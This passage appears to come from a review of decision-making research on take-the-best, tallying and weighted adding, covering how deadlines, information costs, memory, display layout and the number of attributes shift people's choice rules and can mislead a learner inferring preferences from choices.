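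Tasks with a right answer avoid part of this difficulty, since everyone presumably wants the same thing. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage ran such a task in 1999. According to Bröder and Newell's review, time pressure made participants look up less information and search attribute by attribute more often, as take-the-best requires. In a 2008 study, Rieskamp and Hoffrage again found that people relied more on priority rules under time pressure.

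### Facts for sale

People who use a simple rule under a tight deadline may have no choice, so their behavior is weak evidence that they pick the rule because it suits the situation. Arndt Bröder and Ben Newell, working separately before they wrote their joint review, therefore charged participants for information instead of limiting their time. In a hypothetical stock market game, participants repeatedly chose between companies described by four yes/no cues, such as whether turnover had grown in recent months. They could buy as many cues as they liked.

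In *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic* (Bröder, 2000), about 65 per cent of participants made choices that fitted take-the-best when cues were expensive. The percentage was much lower in other studies, and a follow-up experiment traced the difference to the price of information. Participants' searches also matched the rules that Bröder inferred from their choices. However, the game sold cues only in order of validity, the order take-the-best prescribes, which probably raised the figure. Bröder and Newell add that high prices may simply have made people stingy, whether or not another cue would have been worth the money.

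In 2003, Newell and Shanks reported three experiments in which more people used take-the-best when information was expensive, when they knew how valid each cue was, and when the cues fully determined the outcome. But participants differed greatly, and much of their behaviour broke the rule, especially its requirement to stop at the first cue that separates the companies. People bought fewer cues when prices were higher, but still more on average than take-the-best requires. In another 2003 experiment, by Newell, Weston and Shanks, 38 per cent of participants kept buying a useless cue.

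People who keep buying cues after finding a decisive one are easy to misclassify. Suppose a participant learns that only one company has the best cue, buys the other three cues anyway, and then picks that company. The choice is consistent with take-the-best, but the participant didn't follow its stopping rule. The search record doesn't show whether the participant weighed all four cues and found that this company came out ahead, or bought the other three for reassurance and ignored them.

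The order in which people look up information is not a reliable guide to importance either. In a 2004 experiment, Newell and colleagues let participants buy cues about companies in any order. People with enough practice favoured cues that often distinguished between the companies and were accurate when they did. A very accurate cue is of little use if nearly every company has it. Likewise, someone looking for a flat in a neighbourhood where almost every street is quiet might check for a balcony before checking for noise, even though they care more about noise. A website that inferred this person's priorities from the order of their clicks would wrongly rank a balcony above quiet.

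To address the objection that participants were simply being stingy, Bröder and his colleagues kept the price of cues constant and varied how much money the extra information earned. In some versions of the game, buying more cues improved decisions enough to cover the cost, while in others it lost money over time. Across eleven conditions, the share of participants classified as take-the-best users rose with the payoff of take-the-best relative to weighted adding, with a correlation of 0.83. Most people found the rule that paid better, but a sizeable minority in every condition did not.

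Participants were much worse at changing a rule they had already learned. Bröder and Schiffer (2006) switched the payoffs after 80 rounds, and most participants kept using their old rule even though it now cost them money. A hint that the market had changed barely helped. People who had learned to weigh had somewhat more trouble switching than people who had learned take-the-best. Two people with the same values and the same task may therefore choose differently because different rules paid in the past, and a record of the present task conditions would not explain the difference.

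Bröder and Schiffer also gave half the participants in a 2003 experiment a distracting task, counting the nines in a stream of digits while they played. Take-the-best earned slightly more in this game. Without the distraction, 60 per cent of participants used it, but with the distraction only 26 per cent did and the rest used compensatory rules. If weighing were the more demanding process, the distraction should have made take-the-best more common. Bröder and Newell conclude that the distraction made it harder to work out which rule earned more, and that weighing a few yes/no cues on a screen takes little effort. They caution that their tasks had at most three options and six cues, so weighing may still be demanding in larger tasks.

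### Facts held in memory

The effort of remembering can also discourage people from searching for information. In experiments by Bröder and Schiffer, participants played detective in an invented criminal case. They memorized details about the suspects, such as what each was wearing, then learned from witness reports which details mattered most. They then judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. According to Bröder and Newell, take-the-best was much more common in these experiments than in those that showed the facts on a screen.

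When participants had to retrieve the facts from memory, a distracting second task made take-the-best more common, rather than less. Bröder and Newell take this to mean that recalling facts is mentally demanding even though combining them is not. People who had learned the facts as pictures seemed to find retrieval easier than people who had learned them as words.

No one can watch a person search their own memory, so the researchers classified people by their choices alone. Response times give some indirect evidence about the search. Bröder and Gaissmaier (2007) reanalysed published experiments and found that people whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when the rule would have required them to recall more cues, which suggests that they stopped at the first cue that separated the suspects. In one experiment, however, several participants seemed to go through the cues in the order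 that came to mind most easily, a rule called "take the first". Such people decide by the attribute that is easiest to remember. Shoppers may do this too, since everyday purchases draw on both the label and the buyer's memory.

### When a missing fact looks like a priority

When uncovering information takes effort, even someone who weighs everything they know may have good reason to stop early. Suppose the flat-hunter, who gives weights of 4 to a short walk to work, 3 to a quiet street and 2 to a balcony, must click to uncover each fact about two flats, and each flat is equally likely to have or lack each feature. The flat-hunter checks the walk to work first and finds that only one flat is close, which puts it 4 points ahead. The other flat can win only if it has both the quiet street and the balcony and the close one has neither. The probability of this is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and switching would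 then gain 5 − 4 = 1 point. Looking further would therefore gain 1/16 of a point on average.

The person can stop clicking as soon as one fact rules out a reversal, so the search would take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 clicks on average. Searching is worthwhile only if each click subtracts less than 1/16 ÷ 1.875 = 1/30 of a point, which is one sixtieth of what the balcony is worth to this person. If each click subtracts slightly more than that, it is sensible to stop and take the close flat. The person's search and choice then both look like take-the-best, even though their values and the way they combine the facts they have are unchanged.

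This gives a third explanation for why the flat-hunter takes A in a hurry, besides a changed rule and a changed weight. The person may never have learned that B is quiet and has a balcony. This case calls for a different response, because someone who missed those facts will switch to B on hearing them, while someone who has decided to go by the walk alone will not. Stopping early could also be called a change of rule, since take-the-best includes a rule for when to stop.

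This explanation could apply to the deadline experiments. Each problem had twenty boxes, and the students with 15 seconds opened an average of 16.7, counting repeats, so on average at least three of the numbers that weighted adding requires were still hidden when they chose. Mouselab also makes weighing slow, because a person has to remember each number while moving to the next. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch object that Mouselab prevents a quick, largely automatic kind of weighing that people can do when they see everything at once.

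A missing fact can also affect a choice in ways that have little to do with its importance. Payne's review describes several ways people respond when an option's description is incomplete. Some guess the missing value, perhaps from the option's other attributes, and some rate the option lower because it is uncertain. Others give more weight to the attributes they know for every option, because those are easier to compare. If a listing leaves out the noise level of some flats, any of these responses could change which flat a person takes, and a learner that assumes the person knew everything would attribute the change to the person's preferences.

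The layout of information can change which facts people use. Bettman and Kakkar (1977) found that people search in whatever order the display makes easy. When it groups facts by product, as supermarket shelves do, people read more product by product. In a supermarket study, J. Edward Russo (1977) found that shoppers made more use of unit prices when the shop gathered them into one organised list. A learner with only the till receipts could easily have concluded that money had come to matter more to the shoppers, though nothing about the list would have caused that.

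Search and comparison tend to become difficult together. Adding options gives people more facts to look up and may also make the options harder to compare. *The Effects of Task Demands and Cognitive Resources on Information Acquisition* (Peron, 2007) criticises the effort-and-accuracy account associated with Payne and colleagues for not separating a decision's complexity from its difficulty. To test whether people rely on one attribute because other facts are missing, an experimenter can show them all the facts at no cost. If they still rely on one attribute, missing facts are not the reason.

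## Experiments in which all the information is on screen

A comparison website can show the commute, noise level and balconies of two flats side by side, without any clicking. If people used priority rules only because facts were hidden, expensive or hard to remember, they should weigh the facts on a page like this, even in a hurry.

Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, they showed participants all the information. In the second, they hid it behind Mouselab's boxes and set various time limits. People who could see everything could do the equivalent of weighted adding extremely quickly. This result is the basis for their objection that Mouselab itself prevents quick weighing. In the third experiment, they got the same result with more complex tasks. They also ruled out the possibility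 that people were using a more elaborate shortcut or merely registering the pattern of cues.

The same two psychologists describe related experiments in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (2008). Participants saw a table of three or six cues, such as whether a city has an airport or a university, and judged which of two cities was larger. Most people's choices fitted a weighted sum, and the median choice took less than three seconds even with six cues. People also took longer when the cues favoured different cities, even when take-the-best would have needed the same number of steps, so they had apparently noticed cues that take-the-best ignores. Glöckner and Betsch explain this by parallel constraint satisfaction, a theory in which the mind settles on the most coherent interpretation of all the facts at once.

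### Weighing in a second and a half

Choosing between job candidates is closer to expressing a preference, even though the researchers set the weights. In *Fast and effective* (Brusovansky and colleagues, 2018), 26 people chose 600 times between two candidates rated on three, four or five qualities, with a time limit meant to force intuitive decisions. On average, they took about 1.5 seconds and picked the candidate with the higher weighted sum about 86 per cent of the time. The researchers classified 59 per cent of them as using weighted adding and 29 per cent as using take-the-best.

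The weighers were more accurate than the others and no slower. Their accuracy is unsurprising, because a choice counted as correct if it matched the weighted sum. Their speed is more informative, because working out each candidate's sum from five qualities and comparing the two would take ten multiplications, eight additions and a comparison, which nobody does consciously in a couple of seconds. If weighing can happen this fast, the step counts that Payne and colleagues used to measure effort exaggerate how much effort a shortcut saves when all the information is in view.

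### One attribute at random

A person can make choices like these without weighing anything. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) describes a rule under which a person takes whichever option is better on a single attribute. For each choice, the person picks that attribute at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total importance. The rule is closely related to elimination by aspects, and for flats A and B both rules choose A four times out of nine and B five times. Someone who weighed the attributes with a little noise could easily choose B just as often.

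Atun and colleagues simulated thousands of choices between job candidates and estimated how strongly each quality influenced them. The estimated weights for the random rule were almost the same as those for noisy weighing. This makes sense because a quality that decides three times as many choices as another has roughly three times the influence overall. A preference learner who mistook this rule for weighing would therefore still get the relative weights about right. Mistaking take-the-best for weighing leads to a larger error, because it inflates the weight of the most important quality.

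In its simplest form, the random rule is not accurate enough to explain what people do. It picks the candidate with the higher weighted sum 73 per cent of the time with three qualities and 67 per cent with five. Atun and colleagues therefore added a threshold. If the candidates differ by too little on the chosen quality, the person ignores that quality and picks another one. With a threshold of 3 points on a scale from 1 to 9, accuracy rises to 83 per cent with three qualities and 77 per cent with five.

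Researchers often classify people by checking whether their choices on conflict pairs fit weighted adding or take-the-best more often. Atun and colleagues simulated choices with the threshold version and applied this test to them. Weighted adding fit better in 85 per cent of cases with three qualities and 74 per cent with five. Some of the people classified as weighers in the 2018 experiment might therefore not have been weighing the qualities.

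Response times can distinguish weighing from following a priority rule. Suppose three qualities have weights of 3, 2 and 1. In one pair, the first candidate scores 8, 2 and 2, and the second scores 2, 8 and 6. In another pair, the first scores 6, 4 and 2, and the second scores 4, 6 and 2. The first candidate leads by 2 weighted points in both pairs (30 to 28 and 28 to 26), so someone who weighs should find them equally hard. But someone who goes by a single quality should be faster on the first pair, because its candidates differ by at least 4 points on every quality, while those in the second pair differ by at most 2. The test assumes that people decide faster when the difference they are considering is larger, which is a standard assumption in models of response times.

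Atun and colleagues had 54 people in Paris make 450 choices each, with a limit of three, four or five seconds depending on the number of qualities. The median choice again took about 1.5 seconds, and 84 per cent of choices matched the weighted sum. With three qualities, 37 people counted as weighers, and 16 of them were too accurate to have been using any version of the random rule. For the others, the researchers compared the response time for each pair with how widely the gaps between the candidates varied across the qualities. In the simulations with three qualities, the simple random rule had produced a correlation of −0.18 between the two. The participants' correlations were 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 with three, four and five qualities. Their response times depended on the difference between the weighted sums, as expected if people were weighing.

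The people who used take-the-best, choosing by the top quality, were no faster than the weighers, and the groups' median times differed by less than a tenth of a second. But they were slower and less confident when the other qualities favoured the other candidate, even after Atun and colleagues allowed for the size of the gap on the top quality, so they had registered information that did not affect their choices. Pachur cites several earlier studies with similar results. A shop that records only what people buy would miss this hesitation and might conclude that the other attributes did not matter to its customers.

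### When the frugal rule is the slow one

Take-the-best is frugal because it uses little information, and people often assume that this makes it fast. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, tested this assumption by telling 99 online participants to use take-the-best and 107 others to use tallying. Participants judged which of two developing countries would have the higher GDP the following year, based on seven invented economic statistics. For each statistic, a tick marked the better country and a red cross the worse one. The statistics appeared in a new random order every time.

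After practising with feedback, participants judged 72 pairs at their own pace and 72 with a limit of two seconds. Take-the-best and tallying gave opposite answers on every pair. People using tallying followed their rule equally well with and without the limit, but people using take-the-best followed theirs much less often under the limit. Only a cut-down version of take-the-best matched their hurried choices better than chance. In this version, a person checks the most important statistic and guesses if the countries tie on it. Before this analysis, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love had excluded 26 of the 99 people assigned to take-the-best, but only one of the 107 assigned to tallying, for making too many mistakes in practice or missing too many deadlines.

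In a second experiment, with 194 new participants, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love always listed the statistics in order of importance and replaced the ticks and crosses with pairs of words such as "better" and "worse". The result reversed. Take-the-best was now faster and held up better under the limit, while tallying broke down.

This is probably because each layout made a different mental operation easy. People can take in a column of ticks almost at a glance, but they have to read adjectives. The most important statistic is also easier to find at the top of a list than in a shuffled one. In the first experiment, people using take-the-best also had to remember the ranking, because it was no longer on screen during the test. Since Bobadilla-Suarez and Love changed the order and the symbols together, their results do not show how much each contributed.

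As they point out, they also told people which rule to use, so the experiments show which rules people can carry out quickly and not which ones people choose. But if hurried people tend to use whichever shortcut is easiest, a deadline will not always push them towards a priority rule. A flat-hunter looking at columns of ticks might count the ticks instead. If one flat had only a short walk and another had only a balcony, the counts would tie, and this person would have to guess, taking each flat about half the time. A logit model would then give the walk and the balcony the same weight. On a page that described the flats in words and always listed the walk first, the same person might go by the walk every time. The person's own weights would be 4 for the walk and 2 for the balcony on both pages.

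### More attributes

People sometimes use a priority rule even when all the information is on screen. Pachur reviewed 28 studies in which people could see all the information and were not under severe time pressure. The share of participants using a priority rule ranged from 0 to 81 per cent. In a 2003 study by Bröder and Schiffer, 44 per cent of people used take-the-best when they had to recall the facts, and 20 per cent did when the facts were on screen. But Pachur and Marinello (2013) found that take-the-best described almost two thirds of airport customs officers better than a weighing rule did, although the officers read the passenger profiles from a screen.

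Pachur noticed that the studies with many priority users tended to have more attributes. They also tended to describe each attribute in its own terms, such as brown or green for one and round or wedge-shaped for another, instead of using the same plus and minus signs throughout. Research on visual attention shows that people can recognise up to about four objects at a glance but have to count larger numbers one by one. Pachur suspected that the same limit applies to combining attributes, which might explain why the number of attributes matters.

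To separate the two factors, Pachur asked 80 people which of two diamonds was more valuable. The diamonds had either four or eight yes/no attributes. Some participants saw the same pair of symbols for every attribute, and others saw a different pair for each. The importance weights were on screen, there was no deadline, and participants had practised the symbols until they knew them. A second experiment with 160 people added more practice and rest breaks, and used different pairs of diamonds.

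| | Experiment 1, four attributes | Experiment 1, eight attributes | Experiment 2, four attributes | Experiment 2, eight attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using take-the-best | 5 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 1 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Guessing rate when weighing or tallying | 8% | 19% | 8% | 29% |
| Guessing rate when using take-the-best | 8% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Median time per choice, all participants | 4.5 s | 9.3 s | 4.4 s | 12.0 s |

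In the first experiment, 12 of the 20 people who saw eight attributes with varied symbols used take-the-best, compared with 6 of the 20 who saw them with uniform symbols. Despite this gap, Pachur's statistical analysis supported an effect of the number of attributes but not of the symbols. In the second experiment, even among people who saw eight attributes with varied symbols, only 5 of 40 used take-the-best.

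Pachur suggests several reasons why the shift was so much smaller in the second experiment, including the extra practice, the breaks and the different pool of participants. Another reason he gives, the choice of diamonds, also casts doubt on the first experiment. There, take-the-best and weighted adding disagreed on only 10 of the 120 pairs with four attributes but on all 120 pairs with eight. The pairs with eight attributes were also closer, with an average difference between the weighted sums of about 0.3, compared with between 0.6 and 1.0 for the pairs with four. People who saw eight attributes therefore had more to combine and less difference to find, which may have made weighing seem hardly worth the effort. In the second experiment, the two strategies disagreed on 10 pairs with four attributes and 18 with eight, so its smaller shift is probably the better guide to the effect of the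 number of attributes.

Most people in the second experiment still weighed the attributes when there were eight, but those using weighted adding took a median of 13.3 seconds, up from 4.5 seconds with four attributes. They also guessed much more often, which would change a preference learner's estimates even if nobody changed rules. Someone who guesses on 8 per cent of pairs takes the option that their rule favours 96 per cent of the time, and a logit model would estimate that option's advantage as ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.2. Someone who guesses on 29 per cent takes it 85.5 per cent of the time, and the estimate falls to 1.8. A learner that ignored the number of attributes would therefore estimate that people shown longer descriptions cared less about every attribute.

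Giving up on weighing may be a reasonable decision for people facing eight attributes. Across all possible pairs of diamonds, take-the-best picks the one with the higher weighted sum 92.4 per cent of the time with four attributes and 83.7 per cent with eight. With eight attributes, a person who follows take-the-best perfectly would therefore miss the better diamond 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for a person who tries to weigh but guesses on 29 per cent of pairs, if that guessing rate applied to all pairs. The person who tries to weigh would also take far longer.

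Atun and colleagues found a smaller effect of the number of qualities. With three qualities, 62 per cent of choices on conflict pairs fitted weighing, compared with 57 per cent with four and 56 per cent with five. The time limit grew by a second with each added quality, so people had the same time per quality. The top quality's share of the total weight fell from a half to a third, which gave people less reason to go by it alone. They still relied on it slightly more, which suggests that the added complexity was responsible.

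The number of attributes cannot explain the whole range that Pachur found. In one of the studies with many priority users, Bergert and Nosofsky (2007) had people judge which of two pictured insects was more poisonous, after learning from feedback which features mattered. Atun and colleagues point out that take-the-best and weighing always agreed during this training. People could therefore have learned to rely on one feature without finding out that the others could outweigh it. A flat-hunter might acquire a priority in the same way. If the flats near the office are also the quiet ones, choosing by the length of the walk alone works well, and the flat-hunter may keep doing so after moving to a town where the nearby flats are noisy.

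### Hurry without hidden facts

Showing all the information at once lets researchers test whether hurrying changes people's rules when it does not limit what they see. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026), 128 people chose between pairs of stocks. For each stock, four experts predicted good or bad performance, and a table showed how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told about half the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the others to take their time and think carefully.

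The quick group took 5.6 seconds per choice on average and the careful group 9.2 seconds. The careful group chose the best answer that the experts' records allowed 91 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for the quick group. But the rules people used did not differ detectably between the groups. Take-the-best was the best-fitting rule for 9 per cent of the quick group and 11 per cent of the careful group. Across both groups, only 13 per cent used either take-the-best or tallying.

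This is evidence against the idea that people simplify whenever they decide quickly, but it has two weaknesses. First, the model that fitted most participants best, a version of parallel constraint satisfaction, has an adjustable setting that can give the most reliable experts disproportionate weight, so some of the participants it describes could be behaving much as a priority rule would predict. Second, 5.6 seconds is enough time to consider four experts comfortably, whereas people in the job-candidate experiments chose in about 1.5 seconds.

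The other experiments do not fill this gap. The job-candidate experiments gave everyone a deadline, so they have no unhurried choices for comparison. Pachur's participants had no deadline. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love compared hurried and unhurried choices, but told people which rule to use. The most informative experiment would show people eight attributes at once, let them choose their own rule, and randomly assign some of them a strict deadline. People who weighed eight attributes in Pachur's second experiment typically needed 13 seconds, so a five-second limit would almost force people to simplify.

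The number of attributes is so far the best-supported cause of a shift between rules in open displays. Increasing it from four to eight raised the share of take-the-best users by about 33 percentage points in Pachur's first experiment and 9 in the second, though the choice of pairs probably accounts for part of the larger increase. Increasing it from three to five changed about 6 per cent of the choices on conflict pairs in Paris. Unusual layouts can make any rule harder to carry out, but there is weaker evidence that they change which rule people choose.

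Differences between people are at least as large as these effects. In the Paris experiment, the share of a person's conflict choices that fitted weighing with three qualities correlated at 0.59 with their share with five. Atun and colleagues repeated the experiment in another country with 63 people, who decided in just over a second. Of these, 51 per cent counted as weighers with three qualities and 40 per cent with four, compared with 69 per cent for both in Paris.

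This stable difference may not reflect a difference in values. Atun and colleagues gave everyone the same weights, displayed them with every pair, and marked each choice that went against the weighted sum as wrong. Yet when they estimated weights from the choices, the take-the-best users appeared to care far more about the first quality, and less about the rest, than the weighers did. Some participants may privately have disagreed with the weights they were given. Otherwise, about a third of the people in Paris consistently chose as if they had values that nobody had asked them to apply, even though they could see all the facts and saved no time by ignoring any.

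## Theories of what changes when choices become simpler

A person may choose flat A in a hurry and flat B on a free afternoon even if their preferences about flats haven't changed. Psychologists have several theories of what does change. In some, the person switches rules, either because weighing is no longer worth the effort or because a simpler rule has worked well before. In others, the person follows the same procedure throughout but stops earlier or uses fewer facts. A preference learner would need to correct for something different under each theory, and the theories make different predictions about what the person will do once the hurry is over.

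### Effort against accuracy

In 1978, Beach and Mitchell proposed that people choose the rule whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it takes. To measure the effort, Payne and colleagues split each rule into elementary steps. The table counts these steps for flats A and B, leaving out minor ones such as moving from one fact to the next. It assumes that the flat-hunter knows the weights 4, 3 and 2 by heart.

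| Step | Weighted adding | Tallying | Take-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fact about a flat | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Multiply it by its weight | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Compare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 3 |

Take-the-best needs more steps when two flats tie on the walk, because the person has to go on to the next attribute. Over all twenty-eight pairs it averages 4.7 steps. The saving grows with the number of options and attributes. In Payne and colleagues' fuller count, weighted adding took an average of 28 steps for two options with two attributes, and the lexicographic rule took about 21. For eight options with eight attributes, weighted adding took 400 and the lexicographic rule about 173.

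The flat-hunter loses only 1 point in exchange for this saving, because take-the-best picks the wrong flat only between A and B. Using it for all twenty-eight pairs would save 344 steps, so it is the better rule whenever avoiding a step is worth more than 1/344 of a point to the person. Tallying is a worse trade-off. It gets A and B right, but the flat-hunter has to guess whenever two flats have equally many attributes, and those guesses lose 4 points on average over the twenty-eight pairs.

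On this account, a deadline makes each step take up a larger share of the available time, so the flat-hunter switches to take-the-best but keeps the same weights. Payne and colleagues simulated deadlines by stopping each rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. They ran ten rules on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. When weighted adding or tallying ran out of steps, it chose the best option it had scored so far. The lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects chose at random from the options they had not yet eliminated. The table shows accuracy on the scale where weighted adding without a step limit scores 1 and random choice scores 0, for problems that could include options worse than another on every attribute.

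| Rule | Fairly even weights, 150 steps | Fairly even weights, 50 steps | Uneven weights, 150 steps | Uneven weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Tallying | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Weighted adding performs much worse when steps are limited because it finishes with one option before starting the next, so it may run out of steps before it processes some options. The two priority rules first compare every option on one attribute, so they use at least some information about each. Tallying also processes one option at a time, but it gets through them faster.

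The best shortcut depends on the weights. With 50 steps, tallying did best when the weights were fairly even, and elimination by aspects did best when they were uneven. So if people choose shortcuts sensibly, their hurried choices still give evidence about their values. Someone who uses a priority rule sensibly will put the most important attribute first, so the learner can infer which attribute matters most, but not by how much. Take-the-best was the better trade-off for the flat-hunter even when the weights were as close as 4, 3 and 2.

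The best support for this account from Payne and colleagues' own experiments is that students more often compared gambles one outcome at a time when the probabilities were uneven. Each rule takes as many steps with uneven probabilities as with even ones, so the students must have been responding to how well the rules worked, not just to how much effort they took.

However, *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) points out that nobody had specified how people do the calculation. They would have to measure money, time and mental effort on one scale. They would also need a procedure for comparing the rules, and they would have to select that procedure too. A flat-hunter can't find out how much weighted adding would improve the choice between A and B without carrying it out, and by then they have already made the effort that a simpler rule would have saved.

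### Predicting what a rule will earn

Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, avoid this regress by proposing that people learn from experience to predict how well each rule will do on a problem and how long it will take. These predictions depend on features of the problem, such as how many attributes favour each option. People then favour the rule with the highest predicted payoff after subtracting the value of the predicted time.

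A flat-hunter could learn in this way that choosing by the walk to work is safe unless the flat farther from work has both of the other attributes and the nearer flat has neither, which is true only of A and B. This person would weigh A against B and use take-the-best for the other twenty-seven pairs. An observer who saw only the choices would think the person always weighed the attributes.

Lieder and Griffiths compared their theory with simpler ones, including one in which people learn only how well each rule does on average. The simpler theories could explain how people adapt when all the problems are the same type. Their theory could also explain how people switch rules from one decision to the next when the problems vary.

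Calculating the best rule for a given cost of information is hard because the number of possible search procedures is enormous. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) used a reinforcement learning program to find the best rule in a version of Mouselab with six gambles and four possible outcomes. The task showed the probabilities from the start and usually charged a fee for each click that uncovered one of the twenty-four payoffs. At each point, the program estimated whether another click was worth its fee and, if so, which one. Krueger and colleagues then grouped similar click patterns from the program.

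Nobody had given the program any known rules, but two of the groups matched take-the-best and weighted adding. When clicks were free, the program usually looked at nearly everything, as weighted adding requires, and it very rarely did so when they weren't. Take-the-best looks only at the most likely outcome for every gamble, and the program used it more often as that outcome became more likely relative to the others. The two remaining groups were new. In one, the program checked the most likely outcome gamble by gamble and stopped once it found a good enough payoff. In the other, it also looked at the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

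Krueger and colleagues compared the program with 2,368 people, who made 20 choices each. The fifty conditions combined two levels of stakes, five degrees of unevenness in the probabilities, and five click fees. People used the same four procedures as the program and, in most respects, switched between them as it did. They used take-the-best more when one outcome was much more likely than the rest, and the stop-when-good-enough version more as the fee rose from 1 to 8 points. Since everyone was playing for points, these shifts are hard to explain by a difference in values.

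But people earned only 57.1 per cent as many points as the program and made 3.8 fewer clicks per problem. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63 per cent of the shortfall to using the wrong procedure for the problem. More than half of that came from people who picked a gamble without looking at any payoffs when looking would have been worthwhile. Another 23 per cent may reflect burdens the program did not have, such as the effort of moving the mouse and taking in the numbers. The remainder came from carrying out the right procedure badly (7.2 per cent) and from misusing the payoffs they had seen (6.8 per cent).

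A preference learner could use this theory in reverse to infer which values would make the observed choices the best response to the known costs. The 57.1 per cent figure is a reason not to take that inference literally, because the learner would treat a blind pick as a considered response to expensive information or, worse, as a liking for the gamble the person happened to pick. The study is also better evidence about searching than about weighing, since it classified people by what they clicked on. Each person saw only one condition, so the study shows that different people search differently at different prices, but not that any one person would switch.

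### Rules that have paid off before

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, propose that people select rules much as they form habits. (The title stands for "strategy selection learning".) Each rule has an expectancy, which is a running total of what it has earned. If q(i) is the expectancy of rule i, the person uses that rule with probability

P(i) = q(i) / (sum of q over all the rules the person has).

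After each choice, the person adds the payoff r to the expectancy of the rule they used:

new q(i) = old q(i) + r.

The other expectancies stay the same. The starting values reflect how much the person already favours each rule and how firmly. The model also allows for errors in applying a rule. It fitted the choices of Rieskamp and Otto's own participants well, assigning them an average probability of between 0.74 and 0.79.

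In one of Rieskamp and Otto's experiments, people made 168 investment choices and received feedback on them. The environment rewarded take-the-best for one group and weighing for another. On pairs where the two rules disagreed, people in the first group increasingly made the choice that take-the-best prescribes, while people in the second group made it less and less often.

Suppose the flat-hunter starts with an expectancy of 10 for each rule and then makes ten hurried choices by take-the-best, each worth 4 points. The expectancies are now 50 for take-the-best and 10 for weighted adding, so on the first free afternoon the person will still use take-the-best five times out of six. The habit is also very hard to unlearn. When both rules recommend the option the person takes, Rieskamp divides the payoff between them in proportion to how likely the person was to use each. A flat worth 6 points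 would add 5 to take-the-best and 1 to weighted adding, so the ratio would stay at five to one. The rules agree on twenty-seven of the twenty-eight pairs, and choices from those pairs therefore can't shift the flat-hunter towards the better rule.

Even a choice between A and B does little to shift a person toward weighing. Choosing by the walk earns 4 points, which strengthens take-the-best even though weighing would have earned 5. If the expectancies start at 50 for take-the-best and 10 for weighing, one such choice raises the probability of weighing from 16.7 to 16.9 per cent on average. In this model, a priority learned under deadlines could persist through a great many choices made without them.

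Rieskamp tested the learning theory against the cost-benefit account using an experiment that Newell, Weston and Shanks published in 2003. Twenty-four people made 180 choices between shares. They earned 7 pence for each correct answer and could buy up to six cues per choice at 1 penny each. Someone who bought all six could keep at most 1 penny, while guessing would earn 3.5 pence on average. A person who compared costs and benefits at the start would therefore have bought very few cues. But weighing predicted people's early choices better than take-the-best, which became the better predictor only with practice. Rieskamp estimated that fourteen of the twenty-four began with a preference for weighing.

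This is weaker evidence against the cost-benefit theory than it appears, because the participants did not know at first which cues were most valid. The experimenters told them the order only after 60 choices. Someone who used take-the-best from the start, but with the cues in the wrong order, would often have chosen differently from someone using it with the correct order. Rieskamp acknowledges that learning the validities probably slowed the shift he observed.

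Bröder and Schiffer's experiment with changing payoffs is a better test, because it shows what people do with a rule after the reason for using it has gone. Participants chose among three companies' shares, and each fact they bought about a company reduced their gain by 4 per cent. For half of the participants, the payoffs switched after 80 of the 160 choices from favouring take-the-best to favouring weighing, or the reverse. Rieskamp reanalysed the data and classified each person as using one rule or the other.

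| Environment in the second half | Used the better rule, if it was unchanged | Used the better rule, if it had just switched |
|---|---|---|
| Favours take-the-best | 77% | 65% |
| Favours weighing | 70% | 27% |

In the bottom row, everyone faced the same payoffs and prices, and only their first 80 choices had been different. The people who had started with take-the-best were much less likely to weigh. This is the clearest evidence that a priority can reflect conditions that no longer exist.

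It is less clear which habit is harder to break. In Rieskamp's analysis it is take-the-best, but Bröder and Schiffer had found that people who learned to weigh did not switch to take-the-best. Bröder and Schiffer counted more people as weighers because they allowed for several kinds of weighing, while Rieskamp allowed for only one. Both analyses also assumed that participants gave the facts their objective importance, which participants had to discover for themselves. This is probably why Rieskamp's estimate of the error rate was high, at 0.26.

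The learning model roughly fits these results, but it predicts that people adapt more slowly than they did. With Rieskamp's estimates, people who had learned take-the-best would have needed about 100 more choices after the experiment ended before they became more likely to weigh. Bröder and Schiffer propose that people think about costs and benefits when a task is new and then routinely apply the rule they chose. Rieskamp objects that people kept improving throughout the first half, which suggests gradual learning rather than a single decision at the start.

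### One procedure that stops sooner

A person may also have only one rule. Lee and Cummins (2004), in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, treat take-the-best and full weighing as the same process with different stopping points. The person goes through the attributes in order of importance and keeps a running total of one option's lead over the other. When the lead reaches a threshold, the person stops and takes the leading option. If the attributes run out first, the person takes whichever option is ahead.

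For flats A and B, the walk puts A ahead by 4. The quiet street cuts that lead to 1, and the balcony puts B ahead by 1. If the threshold is 4 or lower, the flat-hunter stops after the walk and takes A. If it is higher, no lead is large enough to stop on, so the flat-hunter reads everything and takes B. A deadline that lowered the threshold from 5 to 3 would therefore change the choice from B to A without changing the weights or the rule.

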